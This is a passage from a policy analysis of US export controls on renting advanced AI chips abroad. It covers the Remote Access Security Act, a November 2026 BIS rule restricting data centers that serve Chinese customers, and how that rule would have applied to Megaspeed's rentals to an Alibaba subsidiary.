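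Megaspeed could therefore keep serving Alibaba's subsidiary Apex, assuming Megaspeed's owners were not Chinese. The guidance may even have increased demand for such arrangements, because it reminded exporters that selling directly to Apex was illegal without a license.

BIS did regulate remote access in one situation, the sale of H200s to China. When it began considering these sales case by case in January 2026, it required the buyer to screen its customers and prevent unauthorized remote access. Applicants also had to list remote users with ties to China, Russia, Iran and several other countries. The United States therefore demanded more information about the users of an H200 in Shanghai than about the users of a more powerful Blackwell chip in Malaysia.

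### Making cloud companies identify their customers

The US government had considered a milder approach for years. In January 2021, on the last full day of his first term, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities. The main concern then was hackers who rented American servers to hide their attacks. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI added a requirement to report foreign customers who trained very large models, and in January 2024 the department proposed a regulation covering both requirements. The department apparently never issued a final version, and Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office.

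The proposal would have done little about Megaspeed. It covered American cloud companies and the foreign resellers of their services, but not an independent foreign company that owned or leased its own servers. Identifying a customer also does not stop a legal rental. Under the proposal, the government would have learned how much computing power Chinese companies rented from American providers, which could have helped officials decide whether stricter controls were worthwhile.

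### The Remote Access Security Act

A bill in Congress, Representative Michael Lawler's *Remote Access Security Act*, would let the government regulate remote access more directly. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main statute behind BIS's rules, covers exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country. The bill would add foreigners' remote access to controlled items.

The bill defines remote access as a foreigner's use of a controlled item through a network connection from another location. The definition applies only if the commerce secretary determines that the use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. The bill would extend the existing penalties to people who provide or obtain such access illegally. The secretary would have to keep two congressional committees informed about planned rules and their likely economic effects, but the committees could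 not veto the rules.

The bill would give BIS the power to require a license for rentals, but none would be restricted until BIS wrote a rule. The power would be broad, because the text that passed refers to any "foreign person" and names no countries. Representative Michael Baumgartner, a cosponsor, described the bill more narrowly, telling the House that it was about people from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

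The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 51–0. The full House passed it 369–22 on 12 January 2026, with 39 members not voting, according to the roll call in Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act*. Chemical Facility Security News' *HR 2683 Passes in House* (2026) reports that all 22 opponents were Republicans.

The Senate moved more slowly. Senator David McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, had introduced a companion bill on 17 December 2025, according to the *Remote Access Security Act* page on the tracking site wtfvote.us. Both bills went to the Senate Banking Committee. PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood* still listed the House bill there in August 2026, and no Senate vote on it is publicly known. If the Senate does not pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

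### Should the government control rental?

Supporters mainly argued that renting chips defeats the purpose of the export ban. Representative Bill Huizenga said in the House debate, printed in Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), that "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either". Baumgartner said a foreign customer might use rented chips for purposes such as surveillance, automated cyberattacks and training models that help build weapons of mass destruction. FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), an advocacy group's endorsement, also called the gap a dangerous loophole.

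Representative Gabe Amo, a Rhode Island Democrat, said that Biden's AI Diffusion Rule had been imperfect, but that Trump had abandoned it without a replacement and left no clear safeguards against remote access. He was right about the missing replacement, but he gave the rule somewhat too much credit, since it would have limited chip rental only indirectly.

None of the 22 members who voted against the bill spoke against it in the debate. But there were serious reasons to hesitate, besides the leverage that owners keep when they rent out their chips. A Chinese company that cannot rent Nvidia chips has more reason to buy Huawei's, which would help the industry that the controls are meant to hold back. Restrictions also cost American chip and cloud companies sales, and might push neutral customers toward suppliers whose rules seem less likely to change.

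Restrictions on remote access would also be hard to enforce. A chip shipment has a sender, a recipient and customs papers, while a cloud customer can be a newly formed company with no obvious Chinese owner. To find customers that hide Chinese ownership, data centers would have to investigate who owns each customer, and perhaps what it is computing. A strict rule could burden many harmless customers and still miss some that are determined to evade it.

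The administration's policy also weakened the case for a complete ban on rental. From January 2026 a company in China could hope to get a license for H200s, so it would have been odd to forbid the same company to rent them in Malaysia. This objection did not apply to Blackwell chips, which remained too powerful for the relaxed policy. The case for controlling rental was therefore strongest for large clusters of the newest chips, which Chinese developers could rent but not lawfully buy.

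### A draft in the summer of 2026

The earliest public evidence of drafting is The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China’s Remote Access*, from late August 2026. It said a small group had been at work "in recent weeks", so the work began in roughly July or August, at least two months before the first story about Alice Huang. Officials may have discussed the idea earlier, since the industry had been waiting since May 2025 for BIS to replace the AI Diffusion Rule.

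On 28 August Tom's Hardware summarized the report. The draft targeted remote access through countries such as Thailand and Singapore, and the Commerce Department might show it to trade groups as early as September. There were doubts about whether the department had the authority to issue the rule.

Those doubts are understandable, because BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power was not an export, and the House had just passed a bill to give the agency a power over remote access that the 2018 law did not mention. BIS eventually avoided part of the problem by controlling the shipment of chips to data centers that serve Chinese customers, which is closer to its traditional powers than controlling the rental contract.

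On 12 November, the day Nvidia announced Jensen Huang's resignation, The Information reported that the department was finalizing a "long-awaited" rule on remote access, citing two people familiar with the process. It said the rule could help the department answer its critics. BIS released the rule four days later.

The rule's contents also suggest that some of the work on it began before the scandal. Besides restricting remote access, it repeals the AI Diffusion Rule and tightens the checks that chip factories must make on their customers. McGuire had complained in May that factories such as TSMC's no longer had to look hard enough for Chinese shell companies. Morrison Foerster wrote that people had generally expected only some of the changes.

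Who wrote the rule is less clear. In its press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the president's security staff, had both directed the work and written the text. An agency rarely credits others with writing its regulations. If the description is accurate, the small group reported in August probably included people from outside the Commerce Department. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had criticized Commerce on television three days before the release, so the bureau may also have chosen the wording to shift responsibility for an unpopular rule.

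No official has publicly explained why the draft took until November. Doubts about legal authority are the best-documented obstacle. Industry resistance may also have caused delay, because it had defeated the March plan within days and officials were thinking of consulting trade groups again. NPR reported that the administration had resisted additional rules of this kind before the scandal, so the drafters may also have lacked support from their superiors. Even without these obstacles, three or four months would not be a long time to draft a rule covering data centers, chip factories and several countries.

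## What the November 2026 rule requires

The remote access rule requires a license to ship advanced computing items to data centers that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. It also requires a license for most shipments of those items to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. This second requirement may affect more companies than the first, because it applies even to buyers with no Chinese customers. The rest of the rule tightens the checks that chip factories make and repeals the AI Diffusion Rule.

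### The government's reasoning

Exporters already needed a license to send advanced chips to a Chinese company or its foreign subsidiaries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) calls the new control "a logical extension" of that requirement, since a company that cannot freely receive the chips should not be able to use them remotely in large numbers. BIS says advanced models could help a hostile government develop weapons of mass destruction, disrupt computer networks, steal algorithms or spread disinformation. Its concern includes running such models as well as training them, so the control also covers a Chinese company that only wants to operate a finished chatbot from a data center abroad.

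BIS regulates the shipment of a chip and later changes in its use, without classifying rental itself as an export. A new use or user counts as a "transfer" even if the chip doesn't move, so a data center that starts renting to a Chinese company can need a license for chips it installed years ago.

This lets BIS keep part of its old view that cloud computing is outside the export rules. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* concludes that the rule "materially narrows" that view without entirely overturning it. BIS has a strong legal position when someone ships a chip to a data center that already has large Chinese customers, but its position is probably easier to challenge when no chip is shipped and only the list of customers changes. The Remote Access Security Act would remove much of that doubt, but the Senate has not passed it.

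The copy of the rule on the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) website lists the Department of Commerce as the issuing agency, while the Federal Register's copy lists BIS. The difference probably has no legal effect, because BIS is part of the department. But it fits the press release's unusual statement that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

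### Which chips and data centers the control covers

According to Morrison Foerster, the data center control covers advanced chips (BIS classification number 3A090) and computers that contain them (4A090). It also covers products that reach the same performance but that BIS lists mainly under another heading, such as encryption equipment, and it covers related software and technology. It excludes high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processor in an AI chip, when a company ships that memory separately.

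A foreign server maker cannot avoid the control by putting the chips into its own product. US export rules normally exempt a foreign-made product if controlled American parts make up only a small share of its value. Morrison Foerster explains that companies cannot use this exemption when they know the product will go to a data center that the new control covers.

The rule applies to data centers in any foreign country ("wherever located"), so a Chinese company cannot avoid it by moving its work from Malaysia to Japan or Spain. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), a CyberScoop news report, mistakenly describes the rule in its summary as restricting sales to data centers "in arms-embargoed nations", but the embargo concerns the data centers' customers.

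The rule apparently does not cover data centers in the United States. It applies to exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country, and a sale to a data center in Virginia is none of these, so a Chinese company could still rent chips there. The rule therefore restricts where Chinese companies can rent American chips but does not end the practice. The exception makes some sense, because American authorities can inspect a data center in Virginia and subpoena its records much more easily than one in Johor.

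### Which customers count as Chinese

The control covers a customer if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore is therefore covered as a Chinese company, but an independent Singaporean company is not, even if all its engineers are Chinese citizens. Country Group D:5 also includes Russia, Iran and North Korea, so the control covers their companies too, although the debate has been almost entirely about China.

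BIS tried to prevent the use of intermediaries. The rule covers "direct or indirect access" to computing power provided "to or for" a listed company. If a Malaysian reseller rents a cluster and passes the access on to a developer in Shenzhen, the developer still counts as a customer.

The Bureau of Industry and Security also requires data centers, foreign chip factories and chip exporters to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers and to look for any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in China or the other listed places. This goes further than the license test. A Chinese investor with a 20 percent stake would not normally be a company's ultimate parent, so the stake alone would not trigger the data center control, but a supplier that found it would have reason to ask who actually runs the company. Chip distributors already screen buyers, but now they also have to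 learn about their buyers' customers.

### The threshold of 12 million points

The control applies only when a data center provides a "significant" volume of computing power to the listed companies. BIS scores each chip by its total processing performance, and the threshold is a combined score of 12,000,000 across the chips involved.

Suppose a data center in Spain has 2,000 H100s and rents 500 of them to an AI developer in Shanghai. Those 500 chips score about 7.9 million points, so the operator needs no license. If the developer rents another 300, the total rises to about 12.7 million and the control applies.

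The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s, or 95 ordinary servers. These would cost about $23 million at the prices in Megaspeed's internal records and draw less than one megawatt. Fewer chips are needed to reach the threshold with newer equipment. Four full racks of GB300 chips are just below it at 16-bit speeds, and five racks are above it.

This is very little computing power for training the largest AI models. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take 760 H100s more than ten years. Smaller runs can still produce good models. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, with about 2.8 million hours of chip time on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links. A cluster at the threshold could supply that in about five months. The threshold limits the size of a cluster but not how long a customer can use it, so a Chinese company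 could run a cluster just below the limit indefinitely.

BIS adds together "linked data centers", so an operator cannot avoid the threshold just by splitting a cluster between two buildings. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The firm advises companies with several sites to check whether BIS might count them together, and to consider keeping the computing power for Chinese customers separate.

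A Chinese company might instead rent 700 H100s from each of several unrelated data centers. That could work well for running a finished model, because separate clusters can serve separate users. It would work less well for training one large model, since the clusters would have to exchange data constantly, and connecting them closely enough to do that might make them "linked".

It is also unclear whether BIS counts each customer separately. Morrison Foerster describes computing power provided to "companies", which suggests that ten Chinese customers with 100 H100s each would together exceed the threshold. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* refers to "an entity", as BIS does in its own introduction, which could mean that the threshold applies to each customer separately. The first reading fits the word "aggregate" better and would be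 harder to evade. A cloud company with many small Chinese customers might need a license under the first reading but not the second. Morrison Foerster recommends that companies comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds up computing power.

### Who has to apply, and when

Whoever exports, reexports or transfers the chips must apply for the license if they have "knowledge" that the chips will go to a data center covered by the control. For a new shipment, the applicant could be Nvidia, a server maker or a distributor. A seller that neither knows nor has reason to know about the Chinese customers does not need a license under this part of the rule.

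Ignorance is a limited defense, however. The export regulations define knowledge to include awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen, and BIS can infer that awareness when a company deliberately avoids the facts. If a small cloud company with no evident customers orders 10,000 chips, a seller that asks no questions takes a considerable risk.

The rule also requires a license if a data center begins to supply significant computing power to Chinese companies after it receives its chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security places this requirement on "the owner, operator of the overseas data center, or other party making the transfer", even if that party took no part in the original purchase. Without this provision, a data center could order chips for local customers and sign a contract with a Chinese developer the day after delivery without a license.

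BIS has less leverage over data center owners than over chip sellers. Nvidia has to deal with BIS to stay in business, but the owner of a data center in Spain may never have applied for a US license. BIS would have to learn about the new customer from an informant, an inspection or intelligence. It could then pressure the owner mainly by threatening the owner's future supply of American equipment.

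### Case-by-case review and an exemption for recommendations

BIS will review license applications under the data center control case by case, which is more lenient than its presumption of denial for sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. A supplier that wants to sell a cluster in Japan to a Chinese company's subsidiary would probably be refused a license, but a Japanese company that wants to rent the same cluster to that subsidiary might get one.

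The difference is defensible because an independent owner can cut off a tenant, but it also makes it hard to predict how strict the rule will be. BIS says it wants to undermine Chinese companies' ability to use American chips remotely, which suggests it will refuse many applications. Case-by-case review would also let it approve most of them without changing the rule, for example as part of a trade agreement with Beijing.

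The Bureau of Industry and Security exempts "commercial recommender systems" from the data center control's license requirement, reasoning that they do not pose the same threat to national security. These include the systems that online retailers and social media companies use to choose which products or videos to show each person. The exemption could be valuable to Chinese companies with large shopping or video businesses abroad, such as Alibaba and ByteDance.

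The same chips can recommend products to shoppers and train a language model on the same day, so a data center would need some way to know what its customer is doing. But many cloud providers promise customers not to look at their data. Contracts could forbid other uses, and patterns of network traffic and power use might reveal some violations. An operator that relies only on the customer's word will have trouble claiming later that it had no reason for suspicion.

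### The license requirement for five countries

The rule also requires a license to send advanced computing items to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within one of these countries. This requirement depends on the destination, and the 12-million-point threshold applies only to the data center control. A Malaysian company that serves only Malaysian hospitals therefore now generally needs a license too.

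BIS says it chose these countries because of the risk of diversion, which it calls "higher-than-normal" in one passage and "unacceptable" in another. Megaspeed had operations or projects in the four Asian countries. This requirement is aimed at smuggling, while the data center control is aimed at rental. A license lets officials examine the buyer before the chips leave the seller, whereas an inspector who arrives a year later may find the chips gone.

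The commerce secretary can add countries to the list of five after consulting either the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser. Smugglers can change routes quickly, so a fixed list would soon lose much of its value. But a company building a data center in an unlisted country faces the risk that the country will be added halfway through the project.

The five-country requirement does not apply to chips for a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, as long as the seller meets certain reporting requirements. Microsoft or Amazon can therefore keep equipping data centers in Malaysia without this license, while a Japanese or Malaysian competitor there needs one. Morrison Foerster specifies that the exporter, reexporter or transferor must do the reporting.

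This gives American cloud companies an advantage, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may have intended. BIS says in its press release that the United States wants to promote worldwide adoption of its technology for legitimate commercial purposes. American owners are also easier to supervise and punish. If sellers file the reports accurately, officials should at least have a record of who received the chips.

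American companies remain subject to the data center control despite the exclusion. If an American company in Malaysia rents more than the threshold amount to a Chinese developer, its supplier needs a license, just as any other company's supplier would. The older requirement for Chinese-owned companies also still applies to a company based in California if its ultimate parent is Chinese.

Along with the requirement, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warned governments that it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and will consider import restrictions, new license requirements or a lower status in the export control system. BIS may also blacklist the companies involved or temporarily ban exports to them. The warning matters in Singapore and Malaysia, which do not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. It does not commit the United States to act, but import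 restrictions could affect much more than the chip trade, and both countries sell a great deal to the United States.

The examples below show how the requirements combine. They assume an order of 2,000 H100s and no buyer or customer on the Entity List.

| Buyer and use | License needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese company in Japan, local customers | No | No requirement applies |
| Japanese company in Japan, renting 1,000 of the chips to a Chinese AI developer | Yes | Data center control |
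| Japanese company in Japan, renting 1,000 of the chips for a Chinese retailer's product recommendations | No | Recommender exemption |
| Chinese company's subsidiary in Japan | Yes | Older headquarters requirement |
| Malaysian company in Malaysia, local customers | Yes | Five-country requirement |
| American company in Malaysia, local customers | No, but the seller must report | Exclusion for US companies |
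| American company in Malaysia, renting 1,000 of the chips to a Chinese AI developer | Yes | Data center control |

### What remains of the AI Diffusion Rule

The new rule repeals the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide license requirement. According to Morrison Foerster, it restores the earlier requirements for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. BIS uses D:1 for countries that raise national security concerns, including several former Soviet republics, and D:4 for countries that raise missile technology concerns, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

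The repeal also ends the separate control on the weights of the most powerful closed models, so the export regulations no longer have a special category for finished models. The government nevertheless justifies restricting chips mainly by what such models could do.

BIS kept two parts of the AI Diffusion Rule. One is a license exception for manufacturing advanced computing items, which presumably helps companies that assemble or test chips in countries like Malaysia. The other extends US control over chips made abroad with American technology to every destination. This extension matters for the data center control because Nvidia's chips come mostly from Taiwan. Without it, BIS would find it much harder to require a license when a Taiwanese supplier ships chips to a data center in Spain with Chinese customers.

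### Tighter checks on chip designers

The rule also addresses Chinese companies that design AI chips and have them made abroad. Since 2025, BIS has presumed that an advanced processor is a controlled AI chip for data centers if a manufacturer such as TSMC makes it for a designer that the US government has not approved. The manufacturer then needs a license unless it can show otherwise. One way to do this was to show that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors, compared with 80 billion in Nvidia's H100.

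The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has given designers fewer ways to overcome the presumption in places where AI chips need a license. The same presumption applies to companies that package chips by joining the finished pieces of silicon and putting them in a protective case. Morrison Foerster notes that the options depend on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based. BIS says the change will help it oversee companies that try to use advanced factories in third countries. The change should make it harder for a Chinese designer to order chips through a shell company in Singapore, although an honest designer there may also face delays.

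### The dates, and chips already in place

The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, when the Federal Register published it. Data centers that were already providing significant computing power to Chinese companies before publication have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license if they want to continue. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reported that the rule "takes effect in 90 days", but that period applies only to these data centers. A data center that takes on its first large Chinese customer after 19 November does not get the 90 days, and new shipments to existing data centers need a license now.

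These are the dates that matter to companies:

- **19 November 2026:** The new license requirements took effect.
- **19 December 2026:** A 30-day allowance for certain shipments already on their way ends, if BIS counts it from the effective date.
- **19 January 2027:** Public comments are due. (The sixtieth day after publication is 18 January, a federal holiday.)
- **17 February 2027:** Data centers that already served large Chinese customers must have a license to continue.

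BIS requires these data centers to "obtain" a license within 90 days, so they need an approval, not just a pending application, by the February deadline. An operator that spends two months working out who owns its customers would leave BIS only a month to decide. The rule might force some operators to suspend Chinese customers in February simply because BIS has not finished reviewing their applications.

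A data center that misses the deadline and continues without a license will "face future export restrictions", which is an unusual penalty. BIS does not threaten to confiscate its chips, and the wording suggests the main punishment would be losing access to new American equipment. This may reflect the limits of the government's legal theory, since an operator that keeps serving the same customer with the same chips has neither shipped anything nor changed how the chips are used. An operator that expects to buy more Nvidia chips would still have a strong reason to comply, but one that plans to close in two years or switch to Chinese chips might ignore the deadline.

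Operators without large Chinese customers can generally keep using the chips they have. The license requirement for the five countries applies when chips arrive, change hands or are put to a new use, so it does not require a Malaysian company to remove equipment it has already installed. But if the company sells its data center to another foreign company, the sale could count as a transfer of the chips and need a license.

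BIS's May 2026 guidance allowed "bona fide operators" of existing data centers to keep using and servicing their chips "until further notice". The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) pointed out that the guidance did not define the term. For operators with large Chinese rental customers, the November rule replaces this open-ended permission with a February deadline. BIS can still change the rule after reading public comments, but the comment period ends only 29 days before the deadline, so operators cannot count on a revision in time.

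## Would the rule have stopped what Megaspeed is accused of?

The remote access rule would probably have done much more to limit Megaspeed's rentals to Alibaba's subsidiary than to stop any smuggling. If the rule had been in force in 2024, Megaspeed would have needed licenses to build that rental business, which was legal at the time. US authorities suspect the company of diverting chips to China, which was already illegal. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

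### An invented operator with 10,000 chips

The company in this example is invented. Its owners are Singaporean, it is not on the Entity List, and it has 10,000 H100s in a Malaysian data center. It rents 60 percent of them to an AI developer headquartered in China, which uses them to train language models.

The developer's 6,000 chips score about 95 million points, nearly eight times the rule's threshold of 12 million. To get below the threshold, the operator would have to cut the developer to about 750 chips. With 750 chips, the developer would need about five months to train a model like DeepSeek's V3, compared with about three weeks with 6,000.

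### New chips ordered after the rule took effect

Suppose the operator orders another 2,000 H100s in December 2026. The seller needs a license because the chips are going to Malaysia and the buyer has no American parent. This requirement applies even if the seller knows nothing about the operator's customers, and the seller would almost certainly know the delivery address.

The data center control also applies if the seller knows about the Chinese developer. As Morrison Foerster describes it, the control depends on whether the chips will be used in a data center that provides more than the threshold amount to Chinese companies. The operator therefore probably couldn't avoid the control by reserving the new chips for Malaysian hospitals.

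The license requirement also means that government delay no longer helps a company like Megaspeed. Before the rule, sellers could supply such a company until the government blacklisted it, but now a shipment has to wait until BIS approves it.

The rule would have made the most difference to Megaspeed's $940 million order of July 2025. Aivres would have needed a license for it, and although BIS might have granted one, someone there would have had to sign off on a sale to a company that BIS was investigating.

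The operator could instead put its new chips in a country not on the list of five. Then only the data center control would apply, and only if the seller knew or had reason to know about the Chinese customer.

The developer could also rent chips in the United States, which the rule apparently does not prevent. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, judged that Chinese companies are probably doing this already, though it had much less information about these rentals. It thought the companies most likely prefer other countries because the US government can collect intelligence more easily at home.

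### Chips already in the data center

The operator can keep its existing 10,000 chips where they are. But because it was already renting 6,000 of them to the Chinese developer, it must get a license by 17 February 2027 to keep renting that many.

The operator knows who its customer is, but BIS may not, because there is no new shipment for a seller or customs officer to question.

At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, the contract brings in about $105 million a year. An operator that wants to keep buying Nvidia chips would be foolish to risk its supply for that revenue, especially if it could rent the same chips to someone else. It might keep the Chinese developer as a small customer with 750 chips and look for other customers for the remaining 5,250.

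BIS will have more control over chips that arrive from now on. The Carnegie Endowment noted that BIS could already restrict foreign cloud services by attaching conditions to export licenses, but historically had not done so. Most data centers in Malaysia received chips without a license, so BIS could not attach conditions. Now it could approve a shipment on condition that the operator accepts inspections or has no Chinese customers, even below the threshold.

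Chips bought before November 2026 carry no such conditions, so the Remote Access Security Act would help most with these.

Megaspeed's agreement with Apex, the Alibaba subsidiary, runs to March 2028, so the February deadline would fall in the middle of it. BIS has since blacklisted both companies, so they are very unlikely to get a license.

### A Chinese customer behind a company registered elsewhere

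Suppose the Chinese developer cancels its contract, and a new company registered in Ireland asks for the same 6,000 chips. The operator still needs a license, whether the Irish company is the developer's subsidiary or an independent firm that passes the computing power on to the developer.

The difficulty is finding out, and the operator has the best chance because it can see who pays the bills, where users log in from and how closely the new contract resembles the old one. ABC News reports that data centers serving companies from China and the other listed countries must identify their end users. Nvidia is several steps away and might know only the Irish company's name, if that.

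An operator that made a serious effort and was deceived would probably not have had the "knowledge" that triggers the license requirement.

Chinese companies have used intermediaries before. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* described how companies such as Huawei could obtain controlled chips through third-party buyers or rent data centers abroad. A developer could set up eight front companies that each rent about 750 chips. If the operator did not realize they were connected, each contract would look small enough to ignore.

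Megaspeed's known contracts did not involve this kind of disguise. Apex had little reason to hide its connection to Alibaba when renting was legal. The rule gives other Chinese customers a reason to hide, so some business like that which reporters could trace in Megaspeed's records may become harder to find.

### Chips shipped secretly to China

Finally, suppose the operator removes 1,000 chips (about 125 servers) from its data center and sends them to China under a false description. Sending them there has required a US license since October 2022 and a Malaysian permit since July 2025. The operator would therefore break both countries' laws even without the new rule, and US prosecutors were bringing smuggling cases before it.

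Under the rule, the seller has to tell BIS who is buying new chips and for what purpose before they can enter Malaysia. Inspectors can later compare the application with what they find in the data center. The operator also needs a license to sell the chips to another Malaysian company, so a smuggler who uses a local front company may break US law before the chips leave the country.

Someone still has to notice that the servers are gone. That could be a Malaysian customs officer, a BIS inspector who counts them, or a manufacturer that gets a repair request from Shanghai. Singapore's police could not tell from local records whether servers linked to the Megaspeed inquiry had left Malaysia, and they would not have been able to tell from a US license either.

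Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that BIS has not established how much of the problem new licenses can solve, compared with better enforcement of the controls it already had. This criticism is reasonable because a license helps little if nobody checks on the chips after delivery, and it is stronger if insiders are right that Commerce let smuggling investigations stall.

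Some senators want the Commerce Department to track AI chips directly, according to ABC News. If the tracking worked, it would help more here than an application form, because officials could learn that a chip had moved without sending anyone to Malaysia.

The rule could also make smuggling more profitable, because a Chinese developer that could legally rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia had less reason to pay extra for smuggled ones. But fewer chips may now reach the companies most likely to divert them. It is too early to say which effect will be larger.

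### How much computing power is affected

No reliable public total seems to exist for the computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. BIS gave no figure when it announced the rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026). But the few deals with known sizes are far above the threshold.

For example, Introl's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) says that the Chinese company INF Tech rented 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia, and that Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, secured a deal worth $1.2 billion. The source is fairly weak because it is a data center contractor's blog post. The table compares INF Tech's rental with the invented example and two of Apex's agreements in Megaspeed's records. The scores are estimates for 16-bit work, and Reuters could not establish whether the parties completed the Apex deals.

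| Customer | Computing power | Estimated score | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented Chinese developer | 6,000 H100s | 95 million | 8 |
| INF Tech | 2,300 Blackwell chips | 83–92 million | 7–8 |
| Apex | 2,248 H200 servers | 285 million | 24 |
| Apex | 44,820 petaflops | 717 million | 60 |

Apex reportedly paid Megaspeed and other providers $4.2 billion in advance, which gives a rough idea of one customer's demand. At the hardware prices in Megaspeed's records, that would cover about 90,000 Blackwell chips or 140,000 H100s and H200s. The true number could be lower if the money also paid for electricity, buildings or services.

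The rentals seem to have mattered a great deal to China's leading developers. The Carnegie Endowment wrote in May 2026 that Alibaba and ByteDance appeared to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. If so, the rule could slow these companies down by restricting the rentals, even if it stops no smuggling.

### The supporters' case and its main inconsistency

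John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule as "an important step" that would help protect America's lead in AI. He said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that China had been exploiting such loopholes for years, and that America's most advanced chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy."

That is true of Blackwell chips, but the government has been willing to license H200 sales to China since January. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) warned in February that reopening these sales while Congress moved to restrict remote access sent "mixed signals" about what the United States wanted, and the rule does not resolve this.

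Supporters could answer that the H200 policy has its own limits. License conditions published in the Federal Register in January cap shipments of each product to China and Macau at half the amount sold to US customers. Without the remote access rule, Chinese companies could have rented as many more chips abroad as they liked. This is a fair defense of some control on rental, but it does not explain why selling a chip to China should ever be easier than renting it out in Malaysia.

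### Costs for chip makers and cloud companies

The chip industry's objections to the AI Diffusion Rule help show the drawbacks of the new rule. In April 2025, SIA, the trade association of American chip makers, complained that the Biden administration had not formally consulted industry. It said the rule was "poorly calibrated" and risked undermining US leadership (SIA, 2025).

The complaint about consultation partly applies again, because BIS put the new rule into effect before taking public comments. The complaint about breadth is weaker now because BIS has dropped the worldwide license requirement, exempted recommender systems and set a threshold that excludes small rentals.

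Nvidia may lose few sales at first. To sell H200s to China, a company must show that it will not divert factory capacity from chips for American customers, which suggests that BIS considers that capacity scarce. If BIS refuses a license for Malaysia, Nvidia can probably sell the chips to someone else while capacity remains scarce. It would lose more sales if demand weakened.

Data center owners have more to lose. The hypothetical operator would have spent about $300 million on its chips, and more than half of its rental income might come from one Chinese customer, which it may not be able to replace by February. Even an operator with no Chinese customers will have to pay for background checks and wait for licenses, while an American competitor in Malaysia can get chips without a license if the seller files monthly reports, according to Stan.

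### Costs for the five countries

Governments in the five countries have reason to object to this difference and to how BIS chose the countries. Bureaucracy Times notes that BIS gave no country-by-country evidence of diversion, and that being a center for technology trade does not show that a country tolerates smuggling. The Megaspeed affair helps explain why BIS chose Singapore and Malaysia, but not why it chose Brazil, where the company has no known projects.

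Malaysia could lose a lot of investment. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* said the country had been on track to become the world's third-largest data center location by 2026. It warned that Biden's limits on countries like Malaysia could encourage alternative AI technology led by China. That warning applies less to the new rule, which sets no national quotas and lets American companies keep building in Malaysia. But if licenses take many months, local companies might well start considering Huawei's chips.

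Supporters can reply that these countries should have watched the trade more closely. A license requirement is also milder than a ban, and BIS could remove a country from the list if its government cooperated. The argument would be more convincing if BIS published what a country has to do to get off the list.

### Chinese chips and Beijing's response

Beijing was already pushing Chinese customers toward Chinese chips a year before the rule, though critics of export controls often argue that the controls do this. On 5 November 2025, Beijing ordered all state-funded data centers to stop buying or using foreign AI chips, according to FDD's *Signaling Confidence in Its Domestic Industry, China Bans Foreign AI Chips* (2025), a brief from a Washington think tank.

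This makes the argument weaker for state-funded buyers, who had to switch anyway. It is still a good argument for private companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance, which could choose between renting Nvidia's chips abroad and using Chinese ones at home. But Chinese chip makers still have trouble getting access to the most advanced factories, so they may not be able to replace the lost computing power quickly.

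*Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (Wessner, 2026), a CSIS report published two months before the rule, argued that controls can delay China's progress but cannot secure lasting American leadership. It recommended combining targeted restrictions with sustained investment in American innovation. By that standard, the rule could be worthwhile if it delays Chinese developers by a year or two, even if they eventually manage without Nvidia.

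Beijing may also try to weaken the rule through trade talks. BIS released it on the day Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping during a fragile trade truce. Trump suggested that day that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China, ABC News reported. The same worry could lead officials to approve licenses they would otherwise refuse.

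## Did the scandal cause the rule?

BIS released the remote access rule 18 days after the first New York Times report on Alice Huang and four days after Nvidia announced Jensen Huang's resignation. Officials were already drafting controls on remote access in August, so the scandal did not start that work, but it probably hastened the rule's release and may have made the rule broader. The resignation probably made little difference.

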